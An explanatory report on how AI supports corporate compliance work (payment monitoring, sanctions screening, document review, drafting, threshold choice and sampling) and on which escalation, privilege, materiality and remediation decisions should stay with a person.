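# Human judgement in AI-assisted compliance: escalation, privilege, materiality and remediation

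## What compliance teams decide, and what a human in the loop is

Corporate compliance is the work of keeping a company within the law and its own rules. A company's compliance function is the people and systems it uses to prevent, find and correct breaches of either. ISO's international standard *Compliance management systems* (2021) covers regulatory requirements, industry codes and an organisation's own standards as well as statutes. Much of the work is preventive. Compliance staff assess where the company is most likely to break a rule, write policies, train employees, check suppliers and distributors, and run a reporting hotline. The rest of the work begins when a breach may already have occurred.

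In the United States, the quality of this work affects what happens to a company that breaks the law. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and what compliance duties to impose. They consider whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. A missed offence does not by itself count as failure, since the department accepts that no programme can prevent every crime by employees. If the programme found the misconduct in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the programme was working. The federal sentencing rules in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) similarly offer incentives to organisations that police themselves.

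Companies now use AI for much of the searching and sorting in compliance work. In *How AI is reshaping compliance*, Sullivan, an executive at the audit firm A-LIGN, writes that AI increasingly influences which risks come to light and what staff review first. It is less clear how far companies should use AI for four decisions that come after this work: whether to escalate a matter, what is privileged, whether the matter is material, and how to remedy it.

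### One case from alert to closure

A hypothetical US-listed maker of hospital equipment has revenue of $2 billion and pre-tax income of $200 million. Its monitoring system flags six payments of $200,000 each to one foreign distributor over 18 months, $1.2 million in all. The payments may be ordinary commissions, or they may conceal bribes. The Department of Justice names distributors, along with agents and consultants, among the third parties that companies commonly use to conceal bribes to foreign officials.

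A case like this passes through a series of decisions. Job titles and the exact sequence vary from company to company.

1. Before any alert exists, someone chooses what the system will watch and sets its threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. An alert is a transaction, message or event that the system has marked for attention. Payments that score just under the threshold may never reach a person, so whoever sets the number has settled many cases in advance.

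2. An analyst sorts the alerts into those to close, those to examine and those to examine first. This is triage. Closing an alert is as much a decision as pursuing it. If the analyst takes the six payments for commissions, the case ends here.

3. If the analyst has doubts, someone must decide who else should hear of them. Prosecutors ask whether employees with power to approve transactions know when and how to pass a concern upwards.

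4. The company's lawyers decide whether they should direct the inquiry, and who may receive the documents it produces.

5. A compliance manager or lawyer decides how wide the investigation should be and who will run it. A narrow one would cover the six payments, a wide one every distributor in the region. Prosecutors also ask who picked the investigator, because an inquiry run by the sales manager who hired the distributor would be worth little.

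6. Investigators collect contracts, invoices and messages, and interview the people involved. They decide whom to question, whom to believe and when they have enough. With a distributor they would want to know whether the contract describes specific services, whether the distributor performed them, and whether the pay was in line with that industry and region.

7. Executives, with advice from finance staff and securities lawyers, decide whether investors need to know.

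8. Executives or the board decide what to do about the people involved, the distributor and the control that failed, and whether to tell the authorities.

9. Someone with authority closes the case and completes the decision record, a dated note of the decision, who took it, on what evidence, and what the AI had suggested. Prosecutors look for signs that the company has learned from past cases, so a closed case may well lead to a new threshold.

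### The four decisions

Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority, or to an outside body that the company must inform. At the equipment maker, the matter could go to the chief compliance officer, the general counsel (the company's senior lawyer) or the audit committee (the directors who oversee its accounts). The compliance team decides when to escalate as well as to whom.

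Privilege is the legal right to withhold confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. United States rules separately protect work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for expected litigation. A company has to decide early how to organise an inquiry so that these protections can apply, and later has to decide which documents to withhold.

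A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor, or another protected audience, would want to know it. Compliance staff also use the word more loosely. Wilkerson, a compliance consultant, lists "material" among the things a reviewer must settle about a flagged vendor, but he means something closer to "serious". A risk can be serious for the compliance function without being material to investors.

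Remediation means correcting the cause and effects of a breach, including through discipline, repayment and changes to controls. It goes together with self-disclosure, which is telling an authority about misconduct before the law requires it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* describes the Justice Department's enforcement policy, under which prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully, remediates in time and has no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its illicit profits and compensate victims.

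These decisions usually come in this order for practical reasons. Someone has to escalate a matter before anyone with authority to bring in lawyers hears of it. The lawyers then need to arrange privilege before the investigation creates documents. If two analysts have already exchanged emails speculating about bribery, sending those emails to a lawyer afterwards will not usually make them privileged. The company needs some facts before it can judge materiality, because an investor would view $1.2 million in bribes very differently from $1.2 million in commissions. Remediation comes last because a company can do little to fix the cause until it knows what went wrong.

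The order can change. When a disclosure deadline is short, executives may have to judge materiality before the investigation has established all the facts, and correct the public account later. Some remedies are also urgent, so the equipment maker might stop paying the distributor on the day of the alert. Escalation often happens more than once, for instance when the evidence begins to implicate an executive who would normally receive the report.

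### Scoring models, language models and agents

"AI" in a compliance department can mean quite different kinds of software. A scoring model takes a transaction, a message or a business partner and produces a number or a category based on patterns in past data. The equipment maker's monitoring system is a scoring model. Its output is a ranking, and an analyst cannot tell from a score of 0.91 what the money was for.

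Staff use language models to search contracts, summarise long email threads, translate invoices and draft memos or interview questions. These models are far more flexible than scoring models, and their mistakes look different because they appear as fluent sentences among correct ones. Wilkerson warns of confident but inaccurate answers.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a report or changing a record, as well as producing text. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) contrasts the consequences of a chatbot that recommends a refund with those of software that has authority to issue one. In the case of the six payments, a language model might draft a memo about the distributor, and people could discard the draft. An agent might freeze the distributor's account, or email the memo to the outside auditor, after which people couldn't reliably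 recall it.

The categories overlap. Many agents are built on a language model, and a single product may score payments, write up the results and act on them. The permissions the company has given the software are therefore a better guide than the vendor's label.

The Justice Department's definition of AI is broad enough to include a modest scoring model. It covers systems with full, partial or no autonomy, with and without human oversight, as Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Emerging Technologies, Investigations And Acquisitions Are The Focus* (2024) points out.

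On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", the federal government's current official term for all AI. Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's task force on the subject, urged companies to limit the authority of AI agents, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that companies should be ready to explain to prosecutors what their AI has authority to do. The guidance creates no new legal obligations, but prosecutors will not accept technical permissions, or an instruction to the software to follow the law, as enough on their own to show that a programme is effective.

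### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are relevant.

Suppose a company made ten payments and four of them were improper. The system gives each payment a score, and the company can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Payments flagged | Improper payments among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
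| High | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The high threshold wastes none of the analyst's time but misses half of the improper payments. The low one flags every improper payment, along with four innocent ones that the analyst has to clear. The right choice depends on what a missed bribe costs compared with an hour of an analyst's time, which is a judgement about the business and its legal risk.

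The Department of Justice has prosecutors ask how a company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its models. Accuracy, the share of all items that the system classifies correctly, can mislead badly here. In the example, the high threshold has the best accuracy, at 80%, although it misses two of the four improper payments. The low threshold misses none but is only 60% accurate, the same as a system that never raises an alert. The effect is stronger when misconduct is rare. If four payments in 10,000 are improper, a system that flags nothing is 99.96% accurate.

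Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Analysts learn a system's precision by working through its alerts, but to estimate recall, somebody has to check items that raised no alert, which companies have less reason to do day to day.

### Forms of human involvement

A company that uses AI on alerts like the one about the distributor can place a person at four different points.

The human in the loop may make the decision. For example, an analyst reads the payment records, perhaps with a summary from a language model, and reaches a conclusion that did not exist before.

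The person's role may be to approve what the software proposes. For example, the software proposes to close an alert, and nothing happens until the analyst accepts. Approving differs from deciding because the analyst starts from the software's answer. People tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. At worst, the analyst just clicks to approve. A company has to test whether this kind of review works.

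The person may monitor and intervene. The software closes alerts by itself, while an analyst watches the queue and can stop the software or reopen a case. If the analyst is busy or looking elsewhere, the closure stands.

Or the person may only check a sample of the closed alerts once a month. This can reveal a fault in the system, but it offers little protection in any single case. If the reviewer draws one closed alert in fifty at random, a wrongly closed alert about the distributor has a 98% chance of going unchecked.

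In the strict sense, "human in the loop" covers only deciding and approving. A decision takes effect only after a person with authority to reject it has made or approved it. A junior analyst who has to accept whatever the software proposes is not in the loop, no matter how much of its output the analyst reviews.

Usage of "human in the loop" outside this definition is loose. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* reserves the phrase for cases in which a person approves each decision, and uses "on the loop" for real-time monitoring and "in command" for shaping how an organisation uses a system overall. Military writers make much the same distinction. *Principles into Practice* distinguishes a pilot who authorises each stage of an engagement from a supervisor who watches and can override. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, says that the phrase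 generally conveys a degree of direct human involvement. It also cites a stricter definition from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which defines human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

Other definitions are much wider. Resaro's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a company's glossary entry, includes audits after the decision. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers any system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation. Under that definition, all four arrangements have a human in the loop, and a company could truthfully use the phrase for a system that closes every alert on its own, as long as someone looks at a few of them later.

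The arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the equipment maker's analyst is away for a week with nobody to cover, under a strict arrangement the alert about the distributor is still open when the analyst returns. Where the analyst only monitors or samples, the software may have closed it on the first day.

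## Finding, drafting and ranking: the compliance work AI can support

At the equipment maker, software picked the six payments to the distributor out of thousands before an analyst saw them. It may also have searched the emails and drafted a summary before a lawyer opens the file. These tasks fall into three groups: recognising patterns, drafting text and ranking items by priority. Researchers have tested pattern recognition on payments, names and documents, usually against a known answer, but drafting is harder to score. Ranking is easy to score, but whoever sets it up has to decide how serious each kind of error is, and no test can decide that for them.

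### Monitoring payments

A monitoring system takes in the amount, date, recipient and country of each payment, and often some information about the supplier or customer. Older systems apply fixed rules, for instance flagging every payment above $100,000 to a new supplier. Machine-learning systems, such as the equipment maker's scoring model, learn from past payments that investigators have labelled. Both kinds produce a list of alerts.

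Rules and machine-learning models can fail in opposite directions. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares them on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, about 1,700 of which were money laundering. Simple rules raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the laundering transactions, so an analyst would have had to review about 286 alerts to find each one. A machine-learning model with a very strict threshold raised just 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct (89% precision), but it missed 1,633 laundering transactions (recall below 4%). An analyst who saw only the alerts would probably have overrated the model, because the missed transactions would not have been among them.

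Banks rarely release real transaction data, so most published tests rely on synthetic records. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, cites an older test that used real data from the Norwegian bank DNB, in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

Language models can use material that a scoring model cannot, such as notes on the customer or the text of a policy. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested whether this helps with triage of money-laundering alerts. For each alert, the model received the transactions and recommended whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate it. The table gives the results for escalation. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score with a maximum of 1.

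| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | 0.29 |
| Machine learning on account data | 42% | 66% | 0.51 |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 46% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 0.59 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 0.62 |

On its own, the language model did worse than ordinary machine learning. It became competitive once the system looked up relevant policies, customer details and similar past cases for it. Counterfactual checks improved its results a little further. These checks change one important fact, such as a link to a high-risk recipient, and test whether the recommendation changes as it should. The order of the methods is more informative than the exact scores, and a bank could not count on the same margins, because the data were synthetic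 and the best-scoring system was the researchers' own.

Agents can go beyond triage and trace funds themselves. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cryptocurrency cases, most of them thefts. The agent started with a few known transfers, searched the transaction records, chose which accounts to follow, and decided when to stop and submit a list of related transfers. Median precision was 95% and median recall was 66%.

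Some results were very poor compared with the medians. In the three largest cases, recall was below 2%, although precision stayed above 85%. In the Bybit exchange case, the agent should have found almost 200,000 transfers but submitted 2,085, of which 94% were correct. It had a limit of 50 rounds of searching and left most branches of the network unexplored. In a smaller case, the problem was selection. The agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but reported only one, which it had received as a clue at the start. In two other cases, it reported nearly every relevant transfer along with hundreds of irrelevant ones.

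The equipment maker should expect the same kind of error if it asks an agent to trace where the distributor's $1.2 million went. An investigator could check every transfer the agent lists and find them all correct, even though the list leaves out most of the transfers.

### Screening names and news

Sanctions screening starts with software that checks a company's customers and suppliers against government lists of people and organisations with whom dealings are restricted. Because spellings vary, the software looks for near matches as well as exact ones, and most of its alerts concern innocent people with similar names. An analyst compares names and dates of birth with the list, then clears the alert or passes it on. If the analyst clears someone who is on the list, the company may breach sanctions law.

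In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave this clearing step to three language models that a bank can run on its own computers. The customers were synthetic, but the listed people came from the real UK and EU lists. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that clears an alert only if the dates of birth conflict. The rule sent 298 innocent customers for further investigation, while the models sent 206, 86 and 7.

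The models also wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 of 1,097 listed people, while the rule cleared none. These figures exclude 21 test customers whose dates of birth Huyut had generated incorrectly. All three models had passed a safety test fixed in advance when those customers were included, but none passed once they were excluded.

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model usually treated a small discrepancy in a date as a conflict, contrary to the written policy. Google's Gemma often classed a spelling or word-order variant as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Alibaba's Qwen assessed both the name and the date correctly but still cleared the person. A reviewer who read only Qwen's reasoning in those cases would have found no error.

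A rule can compare dates without error, but a language model is better at telling a variant spelling from a different surname. Huyut therefore suggests using a rule for dates and a model for names, but did not test this. Neither would help with people the initial search misses. Standard matching caught only 69% of listed people when their Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, a much larger loss than any of the models caused. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), which presents a public test built from 293 datasets, argues that even the gap between a matcher that scores 91% and one that scores 99% matters, because screening runs continuously over every customer.

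Adverse-news screening is a looser check for press coverage suggesting that a person or company is a risk. Keyword searches return many irrelevant results. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that takes a name, retrieves the top ten web results and uses a language model to assess whether each page is about the right person, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. These assessments feed into a final score between 0 and 1.

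With three models, people under US sanctions scored 0.73 to 0.86 on average, while prolific computer scientists, chosen because they were unlikely to have a criminal past, scored below 0.03. These groups are easy to separate because a search for a sanctioned person is likely to turn up the sanctions notice itself. People on regulators' watchlists, many of whom had received warnings, fines or bans, averaged only about 0.17. A company's difficult cases probably look more like this group. If the equipment maker investigated only scores above 0.5, it might well miss a distributor whose owner had once paid a fine for false invoicing. The other common error is attributing a story to the wrong person with the same name.

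### Reviewing documents

An internal investigation can involve tens of thousands of emails, contracts and presentations. Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within the scope of a request or inquiry. In active learning, the older form of AI-assisted review, people label documents one after another while the software learns from their choices and brings forward those likely to be responsive. With generative AI, a lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as responsive, and the model labels each document and gives a reason.

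The law firm Redgrave LLP compared generative AI with an older review process on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Both tools came from the software company Relativity. The test was demanding and close to compliance work, because the responsive documents were those showing that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and marked 73 as responsive. Measured against the expert's decisions, generative AI had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, compared with 64.4% and 39.2% for the older process. Generative AI took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, while the older process took 1,123 hours from a team of 24 people.

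Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study as independent evidence for the newer product. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison uneven. For the older process, a document counted as found only if the software surfaced it and a junior lawyer then agreed it was responsive, whereas for generative AI the software's label was enough. The junior lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and these rejections counted against the older process.

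| Who has the final say | Recall, generative AI | Recall, older process |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported (software for one, junior lawyers for the other) | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Junior lawyers for both | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software for both | 88% | 97.2% |

Generative AI's advantage in recall disappears once human review is the same on both sides. The last row makes the older software look better than it was, though, because it reached 97.2% by flagging 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Generative AI flagged only about 10,000, based on its reported recall and precision. Only the saving in labour remains from the original result, and an older method competes with generative AI on that too. Cormack and Grossman report that their own decade-old machine-learning method matched generative AI after people had labelled just 2,000 documents.

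All these percentages measure agreement with one expert. When he reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had accepted, this time with the AI's reasons, he changed ten to responsive. Redgrave LLP presents this as the AI helping an expert to catch his own mistakes. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that nobody tested whether the AI could also have persuaded him to reverse correct decisions, and that a fluent explanation may be persuasive but wrong. No second expert checked his decisions, so the study doesn't show whether the ten changes were corrections or new mistakes.

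Two of the same researchers worked on an earlier study of the same generative tool. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared the tool's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. In the final version, published in a University of Florida law journal, recall was 83.9% and precision 84.7%. A draft that is still online gives recall as 89%. The tool was less consistent when sorting documents by legal issue. Precision depends heavily on how common relevant documents are, so the lower precision in the opioid archive (28.6%) does not by itself mean that the tool performed worse there.

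The scarcity of relevant documents also affects costs. eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn't Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* (2026) summarises calculations by Jeremy Pickens of Elevate, a company that sells legal services. A law firm had reported that generative AI saved half the cost of reading everything in a collection where about 3% of documents were relevant. Pickens calculates that an older method with only 10% precision and 90% recall would have saved almost 70%, with reviewers reading about 27% of the collection. The older software adds no fee per document, whereas Pickens assumes a fee of ten cents for generative AI, or $500,000 for a collection of five million documents.

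AI seems to do especially well where the rules are short and written down. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with lawyers at checking 50 legal invoices against a client's billing guidelines. The best models correctly decided whether to approve or dispute an invoice 92% of the time, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers, and took seconds while the lawyers took more than three minutes. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments. The comparison is also limited because the lawyers had none of the case background they would normally use, and because the expert panel that set the correct answers agreed strongly on which charges to dispute but only weakly on why. The models date from early 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

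The equipment maker could use a model in the same way to check the distributor's invoices against its contract. The model could find that an invoice lacks a description of services, but the invoice may not show whether someone left it out through carelessness or to conceal something.

### Drafting reports, policies and control maps

To write a draft, the system uses a case file, the relevant rules and usually a template. It selects the material it needs, writes the text and, in better designs, checks it against the sources. The result is a draft for someone to correct and sign.

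The most closely studied example is the suspicious activity report, which US financial institutions file with the Treasury when they suspect a crime. Its narrative has to explain who did what, when, where and how. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first tried giving case data straight to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases well but invented transactions and contacts in complicated ones, even when instructed to add nothing. Correcting the drafts took up the time the models had saved.

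The researchers then built a system that splits the job among several agents. Some look for particular kinds of crime, one writes the narrative, and another checks it against the data before an investigator edits it. Six investigators rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06, about the middle of the scale, for efficiency. The researchers converted these averages into percentages and reported that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of the time. Both percentages are less reliable than they look because they come from ratings. Nobody timed the investigators, and the lowest possible efficiency rating would still appear as a 20% saving.

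Torres and colleagues measured drafting errors more directly by checking the reasons their systems gave for each recommendation. When the language model worked alone, 38% of its citations referred to evidence that was not there. It got amounts, dates or their order wrong at a rate of 11% and invented policy at a rate of 14%. In the full system, which retrieved evidence and rejected drafts with faulty citations, these rates fell to 2%, 3% and 2%, but 12% of sentences still cited evidence that lacked the names or figures in the sentence. A reviewer therefore has to open the source, because a real citation can accompany a false statement.

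Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A memo on the distributor might accurately describe all six payments but leave out an email in which a sales manager asks for the invoices to be "kept general", and every sentence would still pass a fact-check. Cameron notes that chronologies and summaries are also harder to test than yes/no labels, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with. The strong results from document review therefore don't apply to the summaries that the same software produces.

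Policy drafting has a similar weakness. Staff might give a model a new anti-bribery law, the company's existing policy and a description of its business, and ask for a revision. The result may be legally accurate but commit the company to things it doesn't do. If the equipment maker's compliance team has only three people, they won't be able to approve every distributor payment in advance, even if the policy says they do. Prosecutors consider whether a programme works in practice, so the company is safer with a more modest policy that its staff follow.

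Language models can also help to map new rules to controls, the steps a company takes to prevent or catch breaches. Given the text of a rule and a list of existing controls, the model breaks the rule into separate duties, searches the list for controls that seem to meet each duty, and produces a table of matches and gaps. A typical error is to match a control to a duty by its wording instead of by what it does. Suppose a new rule requires approval of distributor commissions before payment, and the equipment maker has a control called "finance review of distributor commissions". The model may match the two even if finance carries out its review at the end of each quarter, after the commissions have been paid.

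A company can test this on a past rule change that its lawyers mapped by hand. It runs the model on the original documents, then counts the duties the model missed and the matches the lawyers would reject. Missed duties deserve more attention because a false match is at least visible in the table.

### Ranking and the choice of a threshold

A ranking system sorts alerts or documents by score, and people review them from the top down, stopping at some point. In tests, the top of the list is often very accurate. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes a method for detecting smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers. When the method was combined with machine learning and tested on synthetic data, more than nine of the ten highest-ranked accounts were laundering money. An analyst can use such a ranking to decide where to start, but still has to decide how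 far down the list to review.

The analyst's manager also has to decide what the score should measure. Most models rank cases by how likely a breach is, which may be a poor guide to how serious it would be. A missing receipt for a $40 lunch might score 0.95 while a $200,000 payment to a foreign distributor might score 0.30, even though most compliance officers would want to review the payment first.

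Suppose the equipment maker scores 100,000 payments a quarter and 200 of them breach its policy. The table shows two possible thresholds. The false-positive rate is the share of proper payments that the system flags.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Breaches flagged | 180 | 194 |
| Proper payments flagged | 1,996 | 5,988 |
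| Total to review | 2,176 | 6,182 |
| Breaches missed | 20 | 6 |

At the lower threshold, analysts find 14 more breaches but must do 4,006 more reviews. They review about 12 payments for each breach they find at the higher threshold, while each of the additional 14 requires about 286 reviews. If a review takes 20 minutes, the extra reviews take about 1,335 hours a quarter, or about 95 hours per additional breach.

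Whether the 1,335 hours are worth spending depends on facts that are not in the table. If the 14 breaches are late expense claims, the hours are almost certainly not worth it. If one of the breaches could be a bribe that leads to a prosecution, they may be. The company might also get more for the same money by visiting its distributors. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every breach they see, which becomes less likely as their workload grows. A data scientist can produce the two columns, but choosing between them means deciding how much misconduct the company is prepared to miss. If nobody at the company makes that decision, the company has in effect accepted the vendor's default setting.

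The choice of cut-off is easy to overlook when software produces categories instead of scores. In the opioid study, the generative tool sorted documents into groups such as "highly responsive", "responsive" and "marginal". It reached 88% recall only because the researchers counted the marginal documents as found. Cormack and Grossman criticise the tool for offering two workable cut-off points and no principled way to choose between them, whereas a ranked list can be cut anywhere.

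### Sampling below the threshold

The figure of 20 missed breaches is known only because the example is invented. A real company has to estimate it by drawing a random sample of payments that scored below the threshold and examining them as carefully as payments that raised an alert.

Small samples give less reassurance than people tend to expect. At the higher threshold, 97,824 payments go unflagged, and 20 of them are breaches. A random sample of 500 unflagged payments has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 20. If a sample of *n* items contains no breach, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. For 500 payments that is 0.6%, or as many as 587 missed breaches. The system's recall might be 90%, but based on a sample of 500 with no breaches, it could be as low as 23%.

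The company can find more missed breaches with the same effort by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. In the example, the 4,006 payments between the two thresholds contain 14 of the 20 missed breaches, and a sample of 500 from that band has about an 85% chance of including at least one. A smaller sample should still come from the lowest scores, since a model can miss a whole type of breach, as the name search missed Turkish spellings. When analysts estimate the total number of misses, they have to weight each group by its size, or the heavily sampled band will distort the result.

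A low elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) can also mislead. In Redgrave LLP's study, it was 1% for generative AI and 3% for the older process. The older process still had a recall of only 64%, because few of the documents were relevant to begin with. In the payments example, the system misses a tenth of all breaches with an elusion rate of 0.02%.

The sample must also cover everything that has been excluded, including items that people rejected. In the opioid study, the review team ran a standard check on the documents it had set aside and concluded that it had found 100% of the responsive material, when it had found only 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software trained on the mistake, and the standard check could not detect it. Huyut likewise recommends that banks sample the sanctions alerts that a model has cleared,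 since an investigator will look at the escalated ones anyway. At the equipment maker, the sample would include payments that never raised an alert, alerts that software closed and alerts that an analyst closed. The person who examines them should not know which group each item came from.

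## How to tell which compliance decisions need a person

Sampling can show how often software gets a decision wrong, but not whether the software was allowed to make it. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties, had improperly delegated the decision to AI. A California statute will expressly ban such delegation from January 1, 2027, as Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) explains, and it makes no exception for AI that reaches the right answer.

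Some reasons for keeping a decision with a person depend on what AI does badly, so they weaken as models improve. Others depend on who has the right to decide and who answers for the result, and these would apply even if a model never made a mistake.

| Reason for keeping a person | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is open-ended | Capability | Much weaker |
| Relevant facts lie outside the record | Capability | Somewhat weaker |
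| An error is hard to detect or undo | Partly capability | Weaker for errors a test can measure, otherwise unchanged |
| A law or professional rule names a person | Authority | Stronger |
| Someone must explain the decision and bear its consequences | Mostly accountability | Largely unchanged |
| The decision trades one party's interests against another's | Authority | Unchanged |

### Reasons about capability

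A policy that allows "reasonable hospitality" needs much more interpretation than one that caps gifts at $100. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) compared people with language models in more than 10,000 simulated judgements and found that models can reproduce ordinary people's views of what is reasonable. This makes it harder to defend the once-common claim that AI cannot handle such grey areas. Eloshvili (2025), who founded a compliance company, made that claim in *Smart Machines, Smarter Humans*, giving the example of someone who departs from the guidelines without breaking an explicit rule.

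Models may apply a standard too rigidly. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

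Suppose one of the equipment maker's engineers orders a part without approval because a hospital's ventilator has failed overnight. A compliance officer would probably record the breach and take no further action. A model that behaved like those in the study might recommend discipline or ignore the purchasing policy entirely. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the company should test a current one on its own past cases before assuming it has the same fault.

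Missing facts are a different problem, because even a more capable model lacks information that nobody has written down. Payment records won't show, for example, that the regional manager is the distributor's brother-in-law. Access to more records helps. Retrieved policies and customer details greatly improved the language model that Torres and colleagues tested, and an agent that can search mailboxes and interview notes will find more still. But in FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?*, Rick Grashel of the software company Red Oak notes that staff often have working knowledge that nobody has documented. A witness may also tell an investigator in person what she would never put in an email. This is a reason to involve someone who has the missing facts or will go and get them, since a manager who reads only the AI's summary can't supply them.

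How hard an error is to detect or undo depends on the task as well as the model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes both difficulties among the features that should determine how freely to delegate a task. A company can check in seconds whether two alerts concern the same payment, but it may never learn whether an investigator was right to believe a witness. A better model makes fewer errors, and testing will show the improvement where the company can check the answers. But when it does send a confidential memo to the wrong person, the damage is as great as if a weaker model had sent it.

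### Reasons about authority and accountability

Laws differ in how much of a decision they reserve for a person. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers companies that organise work through an app or website. It says a decision to suspend or end a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation is looser. It allows banks and other covered businesses to automate decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to refuse a customer or change how closely to check one.

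California's new employment law is looser still. From July 1, 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the result. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies". Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* notes a similar gap in the state's statute for lawyers, which bars them from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law".

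Governor Newsom signed both California laws on September 30, 2026, so this reason has grown stronger while models have improved. Legislators can also relax or delay such rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems.

The need to explain a decision is a weaker reason to require a person than it sounds. Models write fluent explanations, but Eric Posner, a law professor whose lecture appears in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, warns that the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Similarly, *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a model can produce persuasive, law-like text without doing the legal reasoning. Human explanations have this problem too, and Posner describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public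 and how they reach them. A person's one advantage is that a lawyer can question her under oath about what she knew and when.

A stronger reason to involve a person is that a person can bear the consequences. "Machines cannot be prosecuted," the chief executive of Cardamon, which sells compliance AI, told FinTech Global. Someone who could lose a licence has a motive to look carefully, and everyone else knows whom to ask. But executives already answer for thousands of decisions that their staff make. Accountability therefore requires a named person who controls how the AI decides, but that person need not make every decision.

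Other decisions need a person because they determine who bears a loss. If the equipment maker tells investors about the distributor early, it protects people about to buy shares but may hurt existing shareholders over a suspicion that turns out to be false. Past data cannot settle what the company owes to each group. A model will still produce an answer, but that answer may depend on which model the company bought. Rizner writes in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now itself an exercise of legal judgement. The need for a person is much weaker once the people in charge have settled the trade-off in a policy. If the board has decided to refund every customer overcharged by more than $50, software can work out who gets a refund.

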